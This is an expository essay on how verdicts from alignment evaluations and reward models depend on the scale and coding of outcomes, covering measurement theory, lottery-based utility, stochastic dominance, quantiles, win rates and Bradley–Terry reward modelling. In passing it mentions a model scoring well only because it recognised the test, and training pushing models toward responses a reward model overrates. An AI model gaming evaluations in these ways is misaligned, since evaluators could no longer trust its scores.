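# Making alignment metrics robust to rescaling and redescription of outcomes

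## What does it mean for a verdict to depend on the scale?

Alignment evaluations test whether an AI system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Almost all of them turn behaviour into numbers at some point. For example, human raters grade answers from 1 to 5, a judge (a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models) scores a transcript, or a reward function assigns points to an agent's actions. Evaluators then use these numbers to reach a verdict, such as "model A is better aligned than model B". Some verdicts depend on how the evaluator recorded the behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Recording it in a different way, equally faithful to the observations, would have reversed the verdict.

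Suppose an evaluator classifies every output as harmful, acceptable or excellent. Model A always produces acceptable outputs. Model B produces harmful ones 40% of the time and excellent ones 60% of the time. The evaluator codes these outcomes as 0, 5 and 10 and compares the models' mean scores. A scores 5, B scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, and B wins. A colleague codes the same outcomes as 0, 7 and 10. Now A scores 7, B still scores 6, and A wins. Both codings rank the outcomes in the same order, and the models' outputs are the same in both cases.

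If harmful is coded 0 and excellent 10, B's mean is 6 whatever code acceptable gets. The verdict therefore depends on whether acceptable is coded above or below 6. The order of the three outcomes doesn't determine that, so an evaluator who averages needs some other basis for deciding.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members still disagreed at the end. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that they were disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". There are several types of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information.

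| Scale | Changes that do no damage | What stays intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one replacement | which items share a class | football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | order and ratios of gaps | Centigrade and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | all of that, and ratios of the numbers | length, weight |

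The changes in the second column are called the admissible transformations of each scale. They preserve everything the scale measures, so the old and new numbers are equally correct. A strictly increasing function is called a monotone transformation, and x′ = ax + b with positive a is called a positive affine transformation. Numbers are ordinal if only their order is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too.

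*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) adds an absolute scale for counting, on which numbers cannot be rescaled. The 40% and 60% in the example come from counting, so they are fixed. To determine the scale type of the codes, Suppes and Zinnes insist that one must know which empirical relations the numbers stand for, as well as the numbers themselves. If the raters only sorted outputs into three ranked bins, the codes measure only order, and 0, 7, 10 or 0, 1, 1000 would be as correct as 0, 5, 10.

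Suppes and Zinnes define a statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity is the same under every admissible transformation. They illustrate this with temperatures. If today's maximum is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, "Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where the readings are 43.3 and 37.8 and their ratio is 1.15. If the temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both scales. The truth of the first comparison depends partly on the choice of scale, which makes it meaningless by this definition, though that is a harsh word for a statement that anyone who knows the scale can check.

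A comparison of means passes this test on an interval scale. If m(A) and m(B) are the two mean scores, replacing every score x by kx + l, with k positive, changes the means to k·m(A) + l and k·m(B) + l. The constant l cancels, and dividing by k restores the original inequality. On an ordinal scale, the evaluator can also move the middle code by itself, as in the change from 0, 5, 10 to 0, 7, 10. This can reverse the inequality, and one reversal is enough to make the comparison of means meaningless on an ordinal scale.

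The cancellation works only because each side is an average. Suppes and Zinnes show that rescaling can make the statement "the sum of these two scores exceeds that third score" false even on an interval scale. For example, 1 + 2 > 2 is true, but subtracting 1 from every score gives 0 + 1 > 1, which is false. A leaderboard that adds up ratings has the same defect if one model answered more prompts than another. The claim that B, with 6 points to A's 5, is 20% better also depends on the scale, because adding 10 to every code shrinks the advantage to under 7%. On an interval scale, an evaluator can safely report instead that the gap between A and B is a tenth of the gap between harmful and excellent.

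Researchers have long disagreed about whether this should stop an analyst from averaging ordinal scores. Stevens himself granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often gives fruitful results. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, restates the rule as a demand for invariance between equally legitimate representations. Marchant, in *Meaningless but useful information*, argues that a meaningless statement can still be useful if its author names the scale.

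### Utility from order, and utility from lotteries

Economists had the same problem with utility, the number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. In the early twentieth century, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only the order of their preferences. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

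An ordinal utility function assigns numbers to options so that u(x) ≤ u(y) exactly when the person likes y at least as much as x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if the person likes y at least as much as x, and z at least as much as y, they like z at least as much as x). Every monotone transformation of the function then represents the preferences equally well. This is a problem for expected utility because it is a mean. Schwarz points out that if the ordinalists were right, which act has the highest expected utility would often depend on arbitrary choices in the measurement.

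Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this problem by looking at choices between gambles. For the three outcomes above, we can set u(harmful) = 0 and u(excellent) = 1 by convention. We then offer a person a choice between an acceptable output for certain and a lottery that yields an excellent output with probability p and a harmful one otherwise. We vary p until the person is indifferent. At that point, u(acceptable) equals the lottery's expected utility, which is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

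Someone who is indifferent at p = 0.5 has utilities in the proportions 0, 5, 10, and someone who is indifferent at p = 0.7 has utilities in the proportions 0, 7, 10. Model B is itself such a lottery, with p = 0.6, so a person prefers A if their indifference point is above 0.6 and B if it is below. The two codings in the example therefore represent different opinions about how much risk of harm an excellent output is worth, and the lottery method can be used to find out which one a person holds.

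The method also works for outcomes outside the range between the two fixed points. To assign a utility to a catastrophic outcome, which is worse than a harmful one, we find the probability q at which the person considers a lottery with probability q of excellent and 1 − q of catastrophic exactly as good as a harmful output for certain. Then q + (1 − q) × u(catastrophic) = 0, which gives u(catastrophic) = −q/(1 − q). If q = 0.99, the utility is −99, so a 1% chance of catastrophe cancels the benefit of a 99% chance of an excellent output. Coding the four outcomes as 0, 1, 2, 3 would not show how much worse the catastrophic outcome is.

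The zero and the unit remain arbitrary. If harmful is set at 1 and excellent at 5, instead of 0 and 1, acceptable moves from p to 1 + 4p. Any two utility functions that the method yields for one person differ only by a positive affine transformation, so the utility is cardinal and comparisons of its means are meaningful.

Schwarz argues that we can assume expected utility in order to measure utility without circularity, because the method infers desires from choices and can fail, since some patterns of preference fit no utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions under which preferences do fit one. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy continuity, which means that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery between those two is exactly as good. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into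 two lotteries, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers. A further technical condition lets us treat a lottery over lotteries as one simple lottery. Some utility function ranks all lotteries by expected value in the same order as the person does if and only if the person's preferences satisfy all these conditions.

Real preferences can break both of the new conditions. Someone who refuses any chance of catastrophe, however small, no matter how many excellent outputs they would get in return, violates continuity, and the procedure above gives no value of q for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which people refuse to gamble their lives for ten dollars, and replies that these people would presumably risk crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

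Independence describes people's actual choices less well. Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices about a draw from 100 tickets. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery with 33 tickets for 2,500 dollars, 66 for 2,400 and one for nothing. Many also prefer a lottery with 33 tickets for 2,500 dollars to one with 34 tickets for 2,400, where the remaining tickets in both pay nothing. The first preference requires 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires the reverse inequality. No utilities satisfy both, so utilities elicited from people with these preferences using one set of lotteries may not predict their choices among others.

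Even where the method works, the number it gives may not measure how much better the person finds one outcome than another. Suppose it gives u(acceptable) = 0.8. The step from harmful to acceptable is then four times as large as the step from acceptable to excellent, which correctly describes the risks the person will take. It doesn't follow that the person finds the first improvement four times as great when no risk is involved. They might place acceptable halfway between the other two and simply dislike gambling.

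Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage warned against this confusion in 1954, and that Kenneth Arrow had called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Even if a separate index of the intensity of preference does exist, it can differ from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* shows that this utility is then an increasing function of the index, which guarantees that the two agree on the order of outcomes but not on the size of the differences between them. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, give the necessary and sufficient conditions for the two measures to form the same interval scale.

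Not everyone accepts a strict separation. *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) credits Patrick Suppes with the view that utility represents differences in preference while keeping its empirical tie to choices. Utilities from lotteries are the right numbers for an evaluator to use when comparing a safe model with a risky one on behalf of the person who supplied them. But they are poor evidence that one improvement matters four times as much as another, and they do not allow comparisons between people without further assumptions.

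### Rescaling, relabelling and redescribing

Besides rescaling the numbers, an evaluator can rewrite the same results by relabeling the options, such as by swapping the names of the two models or the order in which a judge sees their answers. The evaluator can also redescribe the outcomes by dividing them into different categories or recording different features of them.

A metric can be stable under one of these changes and not under another. Suppose we rank models by whose most common outcome is better. Finding the most common outcome requires no numbers, and Stevens allows it even on nominal scales. Model B's most common outcome is excellent, so B wins under any recoding. Now suppose the evaluator splits "excellent" into "excellent and brief" and "excellent and detailed", and B's excellent outputs divide evenly between them. B is now harmful 40% of the time and falls into each excellent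 category 30% of the time. Its most common outcome is harmful, so A wins. Relabelling causes trouble mostly in pairwise judging, where swapping the order of the answers can change the winner if the judge favours whichever comes first.

In all these cases the evaluator changed only the representation. The models behaved as before, so a verdict about them ought to stay the same. Schwarz illustrates this with a pencil that is 19 centimetres, or 7.48 inches, long. It makes sense to ask whether the pencil is longer than a hand, but not whether its length, apart from any unit, is a whole number. An evaluator does want the verdict to respond to changes in what the models do. For example, if B's developers cut its rate of harm from 40% to 20% and the outputs that are no longer harmful become excellent, B's mean under the 0, 7, 10 coding rises from 6 to 8 and B overtakes A.

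The two are harder to tell apart for AI outputs than for pencils, because the same edit can be either. Moving the middle code from 5 to 7 is a change of representation if the raters only ranked the outcomes. If the 5 came from lotteries, because the raters were indifferent at p = 0.5, then changing it to 7 makes a false claim about those raters, or a true claim about other people.

A redescription may properly change the verdict if it adds a distinction people care about. Nobody in the example minds whether an excellent output is brief or detailed, so splitting "excellent" that way should not matter. But people do care about the difference between "excellent" and "excellent only because the model recognised the test", so the verdict may change if the old description left that out and the evaluator adds it. A label can also be part of what raters judge. If they see the developer's name beside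 an answer and grade the answer differently because of it, removing the name changes what they are responding to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a principle of John Broome's about preferences that also applies to these cases. If the context affects how a person perceives an option, a full description of the option should include that context. Otherwise, the context makes no difference to the option, and the preference should not vary with it. Someone still has to judge which is the case, since it can't be determined from the numbers.

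### How preference training uses such numbers

Developers also train models on numbers of this kind. People, or a judge standing in for them, usually start by comparing two responses to a prompt and picking the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to predict these picks by giving each response a single number meant to reflect human preference.

To get from numbers to picks the developer needs a link function, an assumed curve that turns the gap between two values into a probability of choosing the better one. The standard choice in reward modelling is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that Suppes and Zinnes give, every option has a positive strength v, and

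P(a over b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

Reward modellers work with the logarithm of the strength, r = log v, which turns the formula into a logistic curve:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded picks are as probable as possible under this formula. The picks do not fully determine r. For example, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities.

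In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × divergence from the reference policy.

The reference policy is the model before preference training. The divergence is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the probability the trained model gives a response divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. The coefficient β sets how much reward the developer will give up to keep the two models close. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly, since the reward model was trained on ordinary ones.

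The first term of that objective is a mean reward. If we ignore the penalty, B's behaviour has a higher mean reward than A's under a reward model that assigns 0, 5 and 10 to harmful, acceptable and excellent responses. A's behaviour has the higher mean under a reward model that assigns 0, 7 and 10, even though both models rank responses in the same order.

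## Which comparisons of two models survive every order-preserving rescaling?

When outcomes are only ordinal, a comparison of two models' means is safe if every order-preserving rescaling of the codes gives the same result. The comparison of model A (always acceptable) with model B (40% harmful, 60% excellent) fails this test, because changing the code for "acceptable" can change which model has the higher mean. Other pairs pass, and a short calculation identifies them.

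### Means and dominance

Number the outcome categories from worst to best, 1 to n, and give them codes c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ. Let A_k be the probability that an output of model A falls in category k or a better one. Every output earns at least c₁, and it earns the step from c_(k−1) to c_k exactly when it reaches category k. So

mean(A) = c₁ + (c₂ − c₁)·A₂ + (c₃ − c₂)·A₃ + … + (cₙ − c_(n−1))·Aₙ.

Subtracting the same expression for model B gives

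mean(A) − mean(B) = the sum, over k from 2 to n, of (c_k − c_(k−1)) · (A_k − B_k).

A monotone transformation can turn the gaps between codes into any positive numbers, but it does not change the probabilities. If A_k is at least B_k for every k and larger for some k, then no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so A has the higher mean under every coding. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. It means that A is at least as likely as B to reach each level, and more likely to reach at least one.

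Suppose that A is more likely to reach one level and B is more likely to reach another. A has the higher mean if we make the gap just below the first level enormous and all other gaps tiny, and B does if we enlarge the gap just below the second level instead. In the only remaining case, the two distributions are identical and the means tie under every coding. One model therefore has the higher mean under every monotone transformation exactly when its distribution dominates the other's. The same argument works for continuous scores in a bounded range, using a function that rises steeply at one level and is almost flat elsewhere.

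In the running example the two distributions cross:

| | Acceptable or better | Excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% |

If g₁ is the gap from harmful to acceptable and g₂ is the gap from acceptable to excellent, then mean(A) − mean(B) = 0.4·g₁ − 0.6·g₂, so A has the higher mean exactly when g₁ is more than 1.5 times g₂. If B's developers cut its rate of harm to 20% and the repaired outputs become excellent, the new B reaches both the acceptable and excellent levels 80% of the time. It therefore dominates the old B, and no order-preserving rescaling can give it a lower mean than the old B. It still does not dominate A, which has the higher mean if g₁ is more than four times g₂.

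Dominance is less likely on a finer scale. If we draw two distributions over n categories uniformly at random, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/n, which is 40% on a five-point scale and 20% on a ten-point scale. This is because the n differences between the models' category shares sum to zero, and every rotation of the list of differences is equally likely. Exactly one rotation keeps the running total positive until the end, so one model dominates, and exactly one keeps it negative, so the other does. Real models are not random draws, and two versions of one model may differ in a single direction, but crossings, where neither model dominates, also occur in real survey and judge data.

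### Quantiles

An evaluator who wants a verdict on A and B anyway can replace the mean with something that moves with the scale. The τ-quantile of a model's outputs is the lowest outcome such that at least a share τ of the outputs are no better than it. The median is the quantile at τ = 0.5. If φ is a strictly increasing function, the outputs that were no better than x before recoding are exactly the outputs that are no better than φ(x) afterwards. Hence

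Q_τ[φ(X)] = φ(Q_τ[X]).

An order-preserving rescaling φ changes each model's quantile from q to φ(q), so two models' quantiles at the same level keep their order. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) uses this identity to show that a ranking by quantiles does not depend on the utility function.

Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, turned the identity into a rule for choosing the action whose utility has the highest τ-quantile. The rule requires only an ordinal utility function. The value of τ represents a person's attitude to risk, which expected utility theory represents by the curvature of the utility function, and rescaling can change that curvature. B's quantile is harmful for every τ up to 0.4 and excellent for every τ above that, while A's is always acceptable. A cautious evaluator with τ = 0.1 therefore picks A, and one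 with τ = 0.5 picks B. Manski proved that whenever two distributions cross once, the less risky option does at least as well at low quantiles and the riskier one does at least as well at high quantiles. Rostek notes in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that at the extreme values of τ, the rule compares only the worst outcomes or only the best.

Manski and Mullahy (2025) point out in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* that clinical trials already rank treatments by a quantile when they compare median survival times.

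Quantiles are also the only summaries that satisfy the three axioms in Chambers (2009), *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*. The axioms apply to any metric T that assigns each distribution of scores a single score. One axiom, ordinal covariance, requires that if we recode every score by a continuous, strictly increasing φ, the metric changes from T to φ(T). The mean violates this axiom. Another, monotonicity, requires that if one distribution dominates another, T is at least as high for the first.

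The third axiom, semicontinuity, rules out jumps in one direction at the limit of a sequence of distributions. Suppose a model is harmful slightly less than half the time and excellent otherwise, so its median is excellent, and let the harmful share rise to exactly one half. Upper semicontinuity requires the metric at the limit to be no lower than the values that led up to it, so the median stays excellent. Lower semicontinuity is the reverse condition, and it makes the median harmful at that point. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (Bellini and Peri, 2021) states a version of the result for distributions within a bounded range, in which a metric that satisfies ordinal covariance, monotonicity and either form of semicontinuity must be a quantile at one fixed level.

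The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for a model that is harmful with probability p and excellent otherwise. Suppose T gave this model a score other than the codes for harmful and excellent. Some increasing function would then move that score but leave both codes fixed. Applying it would not change the distribution, so T could not change, yet ordinal covariance would require it to. T must therefore equal one of the two codes. Which one can depend only on p, because an increasing function can map any pair of codes to any other pair. By monotonicity, T can switch from excellent to harmful only once as p grows. The switching point is the quantile level, and semicontinuity determines which code T equals at exactly that point.

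Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, require only that applying an increasing function to the outcomes applies the same function to T, even when the function has flat stretches that merge neighbouring outcomes. The other two axioms follow from this one. If the same must hold when the scale is reversed, as when an evaluator records harm instead of safety, only the median satisfies the requirement, at least for distributions without gaps.

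Quantiles can miss improvements on a scale with few categories. When B's rate of harm falls from 40% to 20%, the model's median outcome is still excellent and its tenth percentile is still harmful, although the new version dominates the old one. Manski regarded ties like this as a defect and proposed a sequence of quantiles, in which the chooser compares the next one only if the earlier ones tie. Adding the thirtieth percentile would break the tie here, since it moves from harmful to excellent. A long enough sequence always works, because one distribution dominates another exactly when all its quantiles are at least as high and at least one is higher (a theorem of Levy and Kroll, cited by Manski and Mullahy).

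### Win rates and cut-offs

Chambers's theorem covers only metrics whose value is a point on the outcome scale. Probabilities are not points on that scale, and they give the evaluator additional invariant metrics.

The win rate survives every order-preserving rescaling, because the better output in each pair stays better when both models' outputs are rescaled in the same way. B beats A whenever B's output is excellent, which gives B a win rate of 60%. Developers routinely use this metric. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators compared two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle and one answer being much better at either end. The developers counted a tie as half a win and treated strong and weak preferences the same. They found that using all five grades did not change the ranking of models.

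Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. They require an evaluation to rise with the probability p that annotators prefer the model's output to a competitor's, and to weight each prompt and output by how often it occurs. They prove that an evaluation meets both requirements only if it is an average of h(p) for some strictly increasing function h. The ordinary win rate is the case h(p) = p.

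That freedom brings back the original problem, with probabilities in place of outcomes. Suppose that, against the same competitor, one model wins 60% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57.5%. If we average the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead, the second is ahead, 0.78 to 0.41. One reason to use log-odds is that, as Zhang and Ranganath note, their average amounts to average reward under the Bradley–Terry model.

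An evaluator can also report the share of outputs past a cut-off. Manski showed that this share stays the same under rescaling if the cut-off moves with the scale. "Acceptable or better" moves with the scale because it refers to an outcome, whereas "a score above 5.5" stays fixed. Under the codes 0, 5, 10, none of A's outputs score above 5.5, but under 0, 7, 10 all of them do. B's share is 60% under both.

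Applied to the example, the invariant metrics give these results:

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | acceptable | excellent | B |
| Tenth percentile | acceptable | harmful | A |
| Share of harmful outputs | 0% | 40% | A |
| Share of excellent outputs | 0% | 60% | B |
| Win rate against the other model | 40% | 60% | B |

Applying the same order-preserving recoding to both models' outcomes changes none of these verdicts, yet the verdicts disagree with one another. Requiring invariance rules out the mean of ordinal codes, but it does not determine which measure should replace it.

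### Win rates can go round in a circle

With three or more models, win rates may not produce a ranking. Suppose model X scores 2, 4 or 9, model Y scores 1, 6 or 8, and model Z scores 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. The scores of any two models can be paired in nine equally likely ways. X beats Y in five of the nine, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five.

- X beats Y in five: 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three of Y's scores.
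- Y beats Z in five: 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three of Z's scores.
- Z beats X in five: 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat both 2 and 4.

Each model beats the next with probability 5/9, and none is best. In the 1970s, the statistician Bradley Efron devised a set of four dice in which each die beats the next with probability 2/3.

Dominance prevents such cycles, because a model that dominates another always has a win rate above 50% against it. Large differences in the mean also tend to prevent them. In the lecture *Laws and Orders* (2025), the statistician Thomas Lumley describes a result about many-sided dice with randomly chosen faces. When two dice have different means, the one with the higher mean wins more often. Among dice with equal means, learning that X beats Y and Y beats Z gives almost no information about whether X beats Z. Cycles are therefore mainly a concern among closely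 matched models. Averaging each model's win rate over a pool of opponents restores a ranking, but adding a duplicate to the pool can change it.

### Do rank methods avoid arithmetic?

Lumley has a more basic objection, which applies even to two models. A win rate compares average ranks. We can take ten outputs from each model, in the example's proportions, and rank all twenty from worst to best, giving tied outputs their average rank. The four harmful outputs get rank 2.5, the ten acceptable ones 9.5 and the six excellent ones 17.5. A's average rank is 9.5 and B's is 11.5. Dividing the difference of 2 by the twenty outputs gives 0.1, the amount by which B's win rate exceeds one half.

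In *Ordinal data*, Lumley concludes that rank tests are not really ordinal, since they do arithmetic on the ranks as numerical scores. Lumley is right that this arithmetic weighs gains against losses. The ranks 2.5, 9.5 and 17.5 place acceptable 47% of the way from harmful to excellent, and A would win only if acceptable were more than 60% of the way.

Nobody chose that weighting, and it changes with the data. If B's rate of harm falls to 20%, the ranks become 1.5, 7.5 and 16.5, and acceptable drops to 40% of the way from the lowest rank to the highest. Avoiding harm therefore counts for less as harm becomes rarer. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) makes the general point that the Wilcoxon test, the significance test for a win rate, gives common values more weight per observation than rare ones. Lumley guesses that this weighting is right less than half the time. It can be badly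 wrong for safety. If every harmful output of B became catastrophic, B's win rate against A would still be 60%.

The objection fails if it means that the verdict depends on the evaluator's codes, because changing 0, 5, 10 to 0, 7, 10 leaves every output at the same rank. In *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* (2013), Lumley acknowledges that rank tests are unaffected by any increasing transformation, but calls this "a bug, not a feature". Karch (2021), by contrast, judges the Mann–Whitney test (another name for Wilcoxon's) more appropriate for ordinal data because it is insensitive to the coding scheme. "B has a 60% win rate against A" is a meaningful statement by Suppes and Zinnes's definition, but anyone who uses it to decide which model is better is still taking a position on how much harm an excellent output is worth.

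### Leaving pairs unranked, or choosing a trade-off

An evaluator who refuses to take such a position can rank only the pairs in which one model dominates. In *Ordinal data*, Lumley says that anyone who takes the invariance of ordinal data seriously must either defend a model of the data in which the distributions never cross, or accept that most comparisons are undefined. The first option is defensible in some subjects. Wilcoxon's original example compared two fly sprays, and a stronger spray plausibly shifts the whole distribution of kills upward. *Laws and Orders* contrasts this with antibiotics, where a more effective drug may also be more toxic. Safety training can involve a similar trade-off if it makes a model both less harmful and less useful.

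The alternative is to adopt a rule that ranks everything and accept its trade-offs. *Laws and Orders* extends a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu to argue that any useful test without cycles must reduce each distribution to one number. The median summarises each model by one outcome and ranks models without cycles, yet it needs no scores for the outcomes, so the 2013 piece went too far in concluding that each observation must be given a numerical score.

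Averaged scores do satisfy the independence property that von Neumann and Morgenstern required. Suppose the evaluator adds prompts on which both models always produce harmful outputs, and these make up 40% of the new test. A is now harmful 40% of the time and acceptable 60%, while B is harmful 64% of the time and excellent 36%. B's median drops to harmful while A's stays at acceptable, so the median now favors A, even though the models behave identically on every added prompt. B's win rate between randomly drawn outputs falls from 60% to 48.8%, so that comparison also switches to A. The difference in means shrinks but keeps its sign under any fixed coding. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, as the annotators for *Command A* did, also keeps B ahead, with a win rate of 56%, because the added prompts are all ties.

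Means therefore have an advantage, but only if the evaluator has a reason for the codes. Lotteries can supply a reason, and so can later consequences. For example, *Laws and Orders* mentions scores for self-rated health that Paula Diehr and colleagues based on people's chances of being alive and well at a later date. Lumley adds that the patient or a government minister might set the trade-off instead of the statistician, whose job is to make sure they know that somebody has to set it.

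That person may not have to give exact codes. In the example, A has the higher mean if the step from harmful to acceptable is worth more than 1.5 times the step from acceptable to excellent, so it is enough to judge that the first step is worth at least twice the second. Agreeing only that the first step is larger would not be enough, because the ratio could then be above or below 1.5.

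## What do pairwise choices determine about values, and what do they leave open?

Comparing mean scores requires knowing the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but evaluators rarely run the lotteries that would measure them. Instead, they usually infer scores from pairwise choices. What they can infer depends on how often people compared each pair and on what the evaluators assume about how people choose.

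### From choice rates to gaps

If F is the link function and r(a) is the value of response a, people pick a over b with probability

P(a over b) = F(r(a) − r(b)).

F is strictly increasing, so if we know it, we can invert it to turn any choice rate P into a gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is log(P/(1 − P)). The Thurstone model, the main alternative, uses the cumulative normal curve Φ, so the gap is Φ⁻¹(P).

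| Choice rate | Gap under the logistic link | Gap under the normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Ratio of the two gaps | 4.18 | 3.45 |

The two links measure gaps in different units, so 1.10 and 0.67 do not contradict each other. But the ratio of two gaps also depends on the link, even though it has no unit.

That difference can change which model scores higher. Suppose people pick an acceptable output over a harmful one 99% of the time, and an excellent output over an acceptable one 75% of the time. Model A has a higher mean than the improved version of model B (20% harmful, 80% excellent) if the gap in value between harmful and acceptable is more than four times the gap between acceptable and excellent. The ratio is 4.18 under Bradley–Terry, which puts A ahead, but 3.45 under Thurstone, which puts B ahead.

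More data could in principle show which link is right. Because gaps add up, each link predicts how often people will pick a harmful output over an excellent one: 3.4 times in 1,000 for the logistic link and 1.3 for the normal. An evaluator would need several thousand comparisons of that one pair to tell these rates apart.

Even if we know the link function that converts differences in value into choice probabilities, pairwise choices determine values only up to an additive constant. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. These constants cancel when we compare two models on the same prompts, but not when we compare one model's results on different prompts, so the choices can't show that a model does better on medical questions than on poems.

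If we don't know the link, but one increasing curve applies to every pair, we can still rank the gaps by their choice rates. A pair with a 99% rate has a larger gap than a pair with a 75% rate. Equal rates also mean equal gaps, so if people pick a over b as often as they pick b over c, then b lies exactly halfway between a and c. With enough closely spaced responses, we could keep halving intervals and recover the ratios of gaps as precisely as we liked. In the three-outcome example, we learn only that the step up from harmful is the larger one, not whether it is four times as large.

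Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that assuming the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy (the trained model) that depends on them, and develops methods that learn a policy without specifying the link. The method in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) keeps only the sign of each reward difference, then uses a majority vote over the signs to infer which policy has the higher value. Such a method needs conditions under which the majority and the mean agree, because they can disagree. For example, the original model B beats A in 60% of pairs but has the lower mean under the codes 0, 7, 10.

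### One comparison per pair

All of this assumes that we know the choice rates. Reward modellers rarely do, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate value for each response takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

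When two responses have been compared only once, there is no choice rate from which to calculate the gap between their rewards. If a was chosen over b, the Bradley–Terry formula makes that choice more probable the larger the gap, so no finite gap fits best. The learned gap is finite only because the reward model is a neural network that has to give similar responses similar rewards, which in effect pools choices from pairs it treats as alike. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network's gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward is smooth enough and the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. With a limited dataset, the size of a gap depends heavily on the link function and on which pairs the network treats as alike.

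The link function assumes that each response has a true value, that each annotator misjudges it by some personal bias, and that the annotator picks whichever response then looks better. A logistic distribution for the difference between two biases gives the Bradley–Terry model, and a normal distribution gives Thurstone's. Choosing a link function therefore means choosing a theory of annotators' errors, one that also treats real differences in what annotators value as errors.

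They also propose having annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would tie the free constants together. Such responses tend to differ more in value than responses to the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, annotators would then order them correctly more often. However, annotators would have to compare very different things, such as a good poem and a mediocre diagnosis, and judge which is better.

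### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need accurate gaps. They ask instead for order consistency. For any two responses, the learned reward r̂ should rank them as the true reward r does:

(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) × (r(a) − r(b)) > 0.

If no two responses have the same value under a reward function r, another reward function r̂ orders every pair the same way exactly when r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. This order is enough for best-of-n sampling, where the developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, because every strictly increasing function of the reward selects the same response. It is also enough for discarding the worse of two drafts or measuring how often a reward model agrees with people's choices.

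Since nobody observes the true reward, Sun and colleagues train reward models to agree with annotators and prove that, under demanding conditions, this agreement implies some agreement with the true order. In one case the theorem covers, the reward model must match 99.5% of the annotations, and annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees only that the reward model orders about 70% of pairs correctly. In one of the paper's examples, annotators label only 67.5% of pairs correctly, and no reward model could match 99.5% of labels that noisy.

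In over 12,000 runs with six base language models, Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model with a simple classifier that predicts whether a response will win without using the opposing response as input. They report that the classifier's scores work well as rewards, even though its training objective does not involve the gap between two responses.

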